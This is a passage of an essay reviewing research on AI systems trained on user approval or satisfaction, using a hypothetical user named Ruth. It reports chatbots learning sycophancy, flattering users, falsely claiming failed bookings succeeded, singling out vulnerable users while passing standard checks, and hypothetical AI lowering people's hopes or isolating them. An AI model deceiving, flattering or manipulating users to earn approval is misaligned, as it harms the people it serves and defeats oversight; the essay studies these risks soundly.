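The comparison also exaggerates the danger in some respects. Much of what is wrong with feeds comes from people who write for the algorithm, as people who post furious tweets may do, and a world with simulated characters need not contain anyone like that. A world-designing AI could ask Ruth about every evening, whereas platforms hear from a small fraction of their users about a small fraction of what they see. Its operators might not sell advertisements. Most importantly, Ruth's AI maximizes her satisfaction score, and nearly all of the evidence from feeds concerns engagement. That evidence is a good reason not to build worlds around time spent, but a much weaker reason to distrust satisfaction, which platforms adopted to correct some of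 the failures of engagement.

The existing studies also can't show what happens as optimization pressure rises, because both audits compare one algorithm at one strength with a chronological feed. If Goodhart's law applies, a mildly optimized feed should please people more than a chronological one, and a heavily optimized feed should please them less. The small overall preference for Twitter's algorithm doesn't establish whether it falls before or after the point where satisfaction peaks.

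A platform could test this by building several feeds that give engagement different weights, and another ranked by survey answers. Whole groups of friends would switch feeds together, so that nobody had to leave their friends to try a new one. Each group would use every version for three months. The groups should try the versions in different orders to show whether people mainly vote for the feed they used last, in which case the vote would reflect habit and reveal little about what they endorse. The researchers would then show people how they had spent their time and which posts each version had promoted or hidden, and each group would vote on which version to keep for the following year. If most groups chose the feed with the strongest weight on engagement after seeing this information, the critics would lose much of their case. If support peaked at a moderate weight and fell at higher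 ones while hours of use kept rising, engagement would have failed in just the way the formal models predict.

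## Do AI systems trained on approval serve the people who approve?

Chatbots are a closer test of Ruth's world than engagement-ranked feeds. Companies train them partly on approval, which people give by choosing the better of two answers or pressing a thumbs-up button. A thumbs-up is much more like Ruth's nightly score than hours of use are. Many people also bring chatbots problems like Ruth's with her brother.

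### How approval turns into agreement

To turn ratings into a training signal, developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF makes a chatbot more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

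Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her brother has forgotten her, which is false. Before this training, the chatbot agrees with her 20 percent of the time and corrects her the rest of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Raters prefer agreement to correction 70 percent of the time. In a simple version of the model, each unit of optimization pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.33. The chatbot then agrees 37 percent of the time after one unit, 76 percent after three and 95 percent after five. If raters had preferred correction by the same margin, three units would have cut agreement to 2 percent.

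Optimizing for approval can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic or more truthful. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. That would apply to Ruth, who always rates her own days.

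Users seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People whose side it took felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In this and two related experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism, since the comparison chatbot wasn't neutral. Still, someone who rates a conversation as it ends can't yet know how the advice will turn out, and the other person in the quarrel gives no rating.

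### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025, when 500 million people were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

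A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

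Ruth's operators could easily make the same decision, since all their figures would support the change and they would have only a vague unease about it. OpenAI noticed within days, which is somewhat reassuring, but the change was sudden, and people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If an AI became very slightly more flattering every night for a year, nobody would have such a clear comparison.

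OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by a user on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). An obvious remedy is to collect feedback over a longer period.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) tested how people's reactions change with longer use. They used Llama 3.1, a freely available language model, and found a direction in its internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this "steering vector" makes the model joke, express feelings and talk about itself, and subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. They made five versions by varying the amount added or subtracted, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0.

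They ran two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, each of 2,028 people talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

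The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the main trial.

| What participants reported | Warm versions minus cold versions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
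| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and partly because they found the cold ones more engaging. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after about 12 more conversations. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about the conversations ending, and their sadness rose slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI.

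The warm versions lifted people's mood a little after each conversation, but this benefit also faded, and after four weeks they had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated difference between warm and cold was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. This rules out a gain as large as the 0.09 standard deviations people gained from leaving Facebook for a month. The estimate for loneliness and social connection was also close to zero.

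This result compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show whether talking to either is better than not using a chatbot. The second trial provides limited evidence on that question. People who had personal conversations with the AI for a month finished with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to it only once, but Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

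### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to get more. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still hate to miss it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended.

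For 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Random variation alone would produce this pattern in some people, so the difference between versions is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one extra for every 11 when the conversations were also personal instead of political.

Sadness about an ending is an imprecise measure of wanting, because people can be sad to lose something that was good for them. The researchers also told participants to come back every weekday, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have returned on their own. Participants' stated interest in future AI companionship is better evidence. It rose after a month with a warm version of the AI, while a single conversation had no detectable effect.

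Liking peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, even though the warmest version still wrote coherently. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot that displays too much emotion, or describes experiences it can't have had, may put people off in a similar way. Ratings would therefore discourage a designer from making a companion as warm as possible. But attachment also peaked at about +0.5, so the designer would still end up with the version that people find hardest to give up. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3.

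In the first conversation, the warm versions' lead in ratings was almost three times as large as their lasting lead, but they were still ahead in the twentieth. A designer who saw only ratings would have picked a warm version on either day, without learning that it did nothing for people's health.

### Trials with different results

In a US trial, people felt more and more understood by an AI that agreed with them, whereas this feeling declined in the British trial. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal dilemmas over three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to use no AI. The results may differ because the agreeable AI backed people's own views, while the warm versions in the British trial mainly offered friendliness, whose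 appeal may fade faster.

In both trials, the feeling did little for people elsewhere in their lives. The agreeable AI did no more for emotional well-being than the other two, and it didn't make people feel better understood by other humans. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. The researchers chose topics where the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

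Other trials find benefits. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than students who didn't. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that chatbots built for clinical purposes reduce depression and distress, though their long-term effects are uncertain. These results are evidence against the view that chatbots are generally bad for people, but much weaker evidence for using approval as a target, because these chatbots were built to improve well-being and researchers measured whether they did.

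Results also depend on what the chatbot replaces. The same review cites research in which AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week trial of 296 new university students in which only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Chatting with a supportive AI worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. The students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

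There is less evidence about longer-term effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The study adjusted for the many people who dropped out, but it did not randomly assign people to use the AI, and people whose lives are getting worse may turn to an AI for company.

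### What people approve of in real conversations

Trials can't easily show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

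They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Ruth would be disempowered in the first way if a chatbot convinced her that her neighbours were plotting against her. The second would apply if she stopped caring about loyalty because the chatbot told her it was overrated, and the third if she sent her brother a letter written by the chatbot that didn't express what she felt.

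A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over one moral decision after another. Severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Ruth's conversations with her companions would mostly be about relationships and lifestyle.

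To see what people approved of, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the distortion affected | Approval where distortion was possible | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
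| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The right-hand column partly reflects how the researchers detected distortion. For values and actions, they often relied on expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message the chatbot drafted "wasn't me". People who regret a conversation naturally rate it lower. For beliefs, the signs included users adopting and acting on a false idea, which most of them still believed. Nobody knows how people would have rated conversations that distorted their values without their noticing.

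High approval also doesn't prove that people liked the distortion itself. They rated whole conversations, only some users leave ratings, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer. A further test suggests that training doesn't necessarily pass the problem on. The researchers gave a chatbot 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then used one of the reward models that train such systems to choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones selected. The raw thumbs-up data would lead one to expect a worse result, but the reward model offered no real protection either.

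### A designer who sees only approval

An invented example shows what could go wrong if Ruth's operators had only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge by. Suppose 1,000 inhabitants each talk to a companion one evening, and 800 approve. The AI then tries a more agreeable companion. The new companion leaves 40 people with a false belief, and 90 percent of them approve. It talks another 10 into something they will regret, and 60 percent of them approve. The other 950 approve at the usual rate of 80 percent. That makes 36 + 6 + 760 = 802 approvals, two more than before, so the AI keeps the change.

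The operators could ask for ratings a month later instead. If all 10 people who regretted their actions disapproved, the total would fall to 796 and the AI would drop the change. But a delay doesn't help the other 40, because they don't know they are mistaken. Someone with independent information has to check what they believe.

In Ruth's case that person could be her brother, who can tell her he has been asking about her. An AI that designs worlds might stop him from calling her, which a chatbot company can't do. For anyone who relies on approval, the most encouraging result in the Claude data is the low ratings for regretted actions, but those ratings depend on people finding out what happened.

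Approval can be a poor guide to what helps people, even when the facts are easy to check. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether claims were true, with advice in eight styles. Step-by-step explanations and direct answers were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but participants most liked the style that gave plausible, slightly off-topic context. Each style covered only five claims, so the result is preliminary.

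### People who want to defer

The approval figures may also mean that people often want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat all deference as a loss. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be acting on her own values, and someone who relies on GPS has little need to navigate by the stars. If Ruth is tired and asks which of two letters to send, a companion that insists on exploring her values first would be irritating and rather paternalistic.

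Some people choose agreement even after trying the alternatives. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, without being told which was which. Afterward, 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which some ChatGPT users credit validation with improving someone's mental health, while others say they can no longer trust the chatbot's judgment of their work.

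These preferences deserve some weight, but using an AI can change them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily personal conversations with an AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans.

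Some of these people may simply have learned that the AI was better than they expected, which is a good reason to change their minds. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same 981 people, found that the type of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness or on time spent with real people. Their preferences changed without any measurable improvement in their social lives. A more capable model might also learn to influence the people who rate it, which would make a wish to defer even harder to interpret.

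None of these studies trained a chatbot on approval and then followed its users for long enough to see how their lives went. Kirk's team adjusted warmth directly, in a model much smaller than the leading ones, and tested it for a month on adults in one country. A better trial would train three copies of one model. The first would learn from ratings given right after each conversation, the second from ratings given three months later, once people had seen what came of the advice, and the third would be trained without user ratings. Several thousand people in several countries would each use one copy, or no chatbot, for a year. Researchers would track their health, check some of their beliefs against the facts and ask their friends and relatives how they were doing.

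At the end, the researchers would show each person what their copy got wrong and ask whether they wanted to keep it. If people with the first copy did as well as everyone else and still wanted it, approval would be a much better guide than these studies suggest. The hardest people to advise would be those who did worse, knew it, and still wanted to keep the first copy.

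## Can a designer raise satisfaction by changing what people want?

Satisfaction depends partly on how a person's life compares with their hopes for it. Ruth's AI can therefore raise her score by improving her life or by getting her to hope for less, and no one can tell from the score alone which it did. People lower their own hopes all the time, often sensibly, but an AI designed only to raise the score will use whichever method is easier.

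### Two plans for the cello

Ruth still wants to play a Bach suite in public. Suppose she plays at level 4 out of 10 and would be content with level 8. Her satisfaction with her music is 10 minus the gap between those levels, or 6.

The AI could find her a real teacher. After a year of lessons and nightly practice, she plays at level 7, so the gap shrinks to 1. She takes off 2 points because practising is tedious, so her score is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7.

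The AI could also lower her hopes. It removes recordings by good amateurs from the village library and has her simulated neighbours mention how nice it is to play just for oneself. Ruth still plays at level 4, but she would now be content with level 5, so her score is 10 − 1 = 9. This takes a few lines of dialogue and scores two points higher than the lessons.

The two plans look different if the same Ruth judges both. The original Ruth would take off a point for being steered, but the Ruth with lower hopes wouldn't mind.

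| Who judges | Leave her alone | Lessons | Lower her hopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth with her original hopes | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth with lowered hopes | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The nightly score is 7 for lessons, from the top row, and 9 for lowered hopes, from the bottom row, so the two ratings come from different judges.

Good teaching can even look like a failure. If the lessons train Ruth's ear and she now wants to reach level 9, her score is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, the same as at the start, although she plays far better.

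But lowering Ruth's hopes isn't always wrong. She has admitted that the cello was mostly her father's idea. If the ambition makes her miserable and she will never play well, a good friend might help her let it go. So an objection to the AI's plan needs a reason beyond the fact that it lowered her hopes.

### Which Ruth should decide?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem formally. Most alignment methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to everything the AI might do. In the paper's model, each action can change both the world and the person's reward function, so the same action can be worth 100 to a person today and −100 next month. Someone has to choose which of these values to use when judging the AI's actions, and the paper compares eight ways of choosing.

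The AI could score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. The first exposure lowers the AI's score by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100, so the AI is ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, permanently changing someone always raises the AI's total score if the changed person is easier to please and the AI plans far enough ahead. Suppose changing Ruth's hopes made her unhappy for a month and lost the AI 120 points compared with giving her lessons. If the change then gained two points a day, the AI would make up the loss in 60 days.

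An AI that planned only a day ahead would have no reason to change what people want if doing so raised satisfaction only later. But it would also miss harms that take time to appear, such as readers losing trust in a feed because of its misleading headlines.

Judging everything by *final* preferences gives the AI even more freedom, because earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her, and she ends up eating junk food contentedly. She approves of this outcome by the end, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the request. Chatbot training usually resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

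Using Ruth's *initial* preferences would protect her from her scripted neighbours, since the top row of the table favours lessons. But it would also stop her from changing her mind for good reasons. If she arrived convinced that her brother despised her, the AI would keep acting on that belief after she had begun to doubt it. The rule also doesn't prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

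The last of these rules uses the preferences a person would have had on an *unchanged course*, without the AI. It allows for ordinary growth but gives the AI no credit for helping someone grow beyond that. If Ruth would have lost interest in performing anyway, the bottom row applies and the AI has no reason to find her a teacher. Applying the rule also requires a reasonably clear idea of life without the AI. Switching off a feed can show what life is like without it, but in Ruth's village the AI chose the neighbours, the library and the length of the evenings, so there is no unchanged course.

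Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. They also point out that we can judge two cases differently even when their numbers are the same. If Bob's new interest were in classical music instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to encourage it. A designer therefore can't tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

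### Training chatbots on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit its users. They had a small language model with ordinary safety training talk to simulated users, played by other language models, about personal problems, risky decisions, politics and travel bookings. The simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the results several times.

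Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage, flatter or mislead users when that earned approval. In the booking conversations, where its tool was broken, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. Because it couldn't supply the ticket, it discouraged users from wanting to travel, much as Ruth's AI influenced her hopes.

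In the conversations about personal problems, the chatbot learned to pick out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2 percent of users, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers chose situations where they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded, and simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones.

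Companies have since trained chatbots on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly to earn heart emojis. The most strongly optimized version received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes for no reason, because people tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. But in version 12, the reward model's ratings jumped and emoji use rose sharply while real engagement fell. The team corrected this in later versions.

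So optimizing for real users' reactions produces tricks, but those reported here are much milder than the ones in the simulations. Neither Meta study measured whether users came to want different things.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

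The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt, but their only evidence is that people found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. Together, these studies show that training on approval can teach a chatbot tricks and that a chatbot can shift people's values when told to. They don't show that training on real users' approval leads a chatbot to shift people's values on its own.

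### Seven weeks with X's algorithm

The best evidence that a working product changes what people care about comes from an experiment on a social media feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to keep using the assigned feed for about seven weeks.

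Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and became somewhat more conservative on current issues. About 25 percent of the switchers called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't switch. The switchers were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The shift across all the questions about policy and current events was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, and party loyalty didn't change.

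Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the roughly 3,800 people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Those who switched it on followed more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

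The study doesn't quite prove that the change is permanent, because nobody turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default. The study also doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it may be a by-product of promoting whatever gets attention.

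The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on later endorsement. If X had asked these users after seven weeks whether they approved of their feed, the feed would already have changed their opinions and sources of news. Their approval might still have been well founded, since some may have met good arguments they hadn't heard before, but it couldn't have shown whether those arguments were why they changed. A satisfaction score wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers found no significant effect on well-being.

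The shift was visible only because similar people had stayed on the other feed. Ruth's operators could detect such a shift by introducing the new neighbours to only half the village, then comparing the two halves' hopes as well as their satisfaction.

### Education or manipulation?

Schools change what children want, and most people are glad they do. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. Ruth's two plans show how well several tests make this distinction.

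A disclosure rule would require the AI to tell Ruth what it is trying to change. Lessons would easily meet this rule, because they still work when she knows her teacher wants her to play better. The scripted neighbours would probably influence her much less if she knew about the script. But a warning may not be enough, because Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers had warned them. Disclosure alone also wouldn't rule out an AI openly telling Ruth, as a therapist might, that she would be happier if she expected less.

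One test is whether the person consented to the change beforehand. The original Ruth would accept lessons but refuse to have her hopes lowered, so only the lessons would pass, provided the test requires consent to the particular change. If it were enough that she had agreed on arrival to let the AI make her happy, both plans would pass. Some people would refuse even that general agreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Consent also works badly for discoveries, because nobody can give fully informed consent to falling in love with music they have never heard.

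**Reversibility.** This test comes close to ranking the plans in the wrong order. The operators can restore the recordings and rewrite the neighbours in an afternoon, whereas Ruth can't unlearn how to hear a wrong note. But restoring the library may not restore her ambition. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) offers a more hopeful model, in which people who notice their opinions drifting click less and so limit the change. Suppose someone's original opinion is 0 and the feed always recommends 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion (0.5), the previous one (0.3) and the recommendation (0.2). If the person clicks constantly, their opinion reaches about 0.29. Two steps after they stop, it is back to 0.04. They recover because the model assumes that their original opinion keeps pulling them back and that they remember it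 well enough to notice the drift. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, since the accounts people follow can keep pulling them the other way.

**Limits on size and error.** *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would limit how far an AI may move someone's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. It would also forbid the AI to make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. Hiding the recordings fails the second condition if it leads Ruth to underestimate what amateurs can do. Neighbours who told her only true and discouraging things might pass. The limit on size applies whether preferences grow or shrink, so a strict limit would rule out a teacher who transformed her taste. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor rather than with no intervention, which would allow the lessons. They acknowledge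 that leaving people alone is also a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

**Approval by earlier and later selves.** Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The rule forbids lowering Ruth's hopes because the original Ruth rates that at 5 and being left alone at 6. It also forbids lessons because a Ruth with lowered hopes would rate them at 8 and being left alone at 9. The AI may therefore do nothing, which Kanwal and Tran expect would often happen in practice.

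Under a weaker rule, we would consult only the Ruth who exists before the plan and the Ruth it produces. Lessons then pass, because we would not consult a Ruth with lowered hopes. They pass even if they train her ear so well that her nightly score stays at 6, since the Ruth who now wants to reach level 9 would rate her old playing at only 5. The plan to lower her hopes still fails. Of all these tests, this one fits the two plans best.

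A drawback of this rule is that the earlier Ruth can veto changes that the later Ruth would be grateful for. If she arrived too bitter to want any reconciliation with her brother, the AI couldn't help her towards one. The AI could also get round the rule by making changes too small for her to object to, such as lowering her hopes by a hundredth of a point a night for 300 nights. To prevent this, the operators would have to compare what she wanted after each change with what she wanted when she entered, but after twenty years that would hold her to wishes she had when she was much younger. They could instead update the record of her wishes every few years, at the end of a month spent outside, when the AI's recent influence on her answers would be weakest.

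## Is contentment with deprivation a good life?

Even without AI, people often come to want less because poverty, prejudice or bad luck has left them few options. Such wants are usually called adaptive preferences, a term from the social theorist Jon Elster. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour.

### The fox and the grapes

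La Fontaine ends his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox did better than to complain. In the title chapter of *Sour grapes*, Elster explains why the fox's indifference is a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A planner who keeps the grapes from the fox deprives him of nothing he wants. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

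The fox in the fable has a false belief about how the grapes taste, but he could instead have stopped wanting grapes without believing anything false. Richard Holton notes in a preface to Elster's book that if satisfying wants is all that matters, adapting our wants to the world should be just as good as getting what we want. Elster objects that if wants could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them equally well, and we couldn't use the theory to choose between policies. It also seems obvious to him that the fox would be better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

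Elster objects to only some ways of learning to want less. Stoics and Buddhists try to want only what they can have because they have decided that this is a better way to live, which he calls character planning. The fox's wants, by contrast, changed "behind his back", through a process he neither chose nor noticed. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) adds that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit, for example, which fits badly with his dislike of these grapes.

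The distinction is hard for an observer to apply, since both people say they are content, and it can be hard for the two people themselves. Elster stresses that people can't reach some states of mind by aiming at them, just as trying to sleep keeps insomniacs awake. Someone who sets out to become content may succeed only because years of routine produced most of the change without their noticing.

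### From small mercies to a list of capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen thought this problem discredited satisfaction as a measure of poor people's well-being. In a 1990 passage that Clark, D’Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) quote in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, he wrote that people who have long been deprived "do not go on weeping all the time". They take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what seems realistic. They can then seem fairly well off when judged by pleasure or satisfied desire, even though they lack food, decent clothes and basic education. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, or what they are really able to do and be.

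Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of ten capabilities in *Women and Human Development* (2000), including bodily health, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. One of her examples is a group of severely malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. A satisfaction survey would probably have shown that the programme made them worse off, although they had lost nothing and were now asking for water.

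Nussbaum concludes that a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capability, whether or not they currently ask for it. She still gives people's wants a supporting role. People who have gained a capability such as reading rarely want to give it up, and she takes this as evidence that it belongs on her list of capabilities.

### Three contented people

Suppose three people each rate their satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. Thomas sold a business at forty to join a monastery, where he owns nothing and spends much of the day in silence. Meena's parents took her out of school at nine, and she cried about it for a year. Now forty-five, she runs a busy household, can't read, and says school is wasted on girls. Nora was born in Ruth's village after her parents moved in. She has good food, cheerful neighbours and a chess opponent who loses on purpose, and she has never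 left or wanted to.

Thomas resembles Elster's Stoic, and Meena resembles the fox. Nora resembles neither, because her wants never shrank. They were limited from the start by village life, like those of the orphan who trained as a monk and couldn't imagine becoming a cook. Four other philosophers disagree about how much these three ratings should count.

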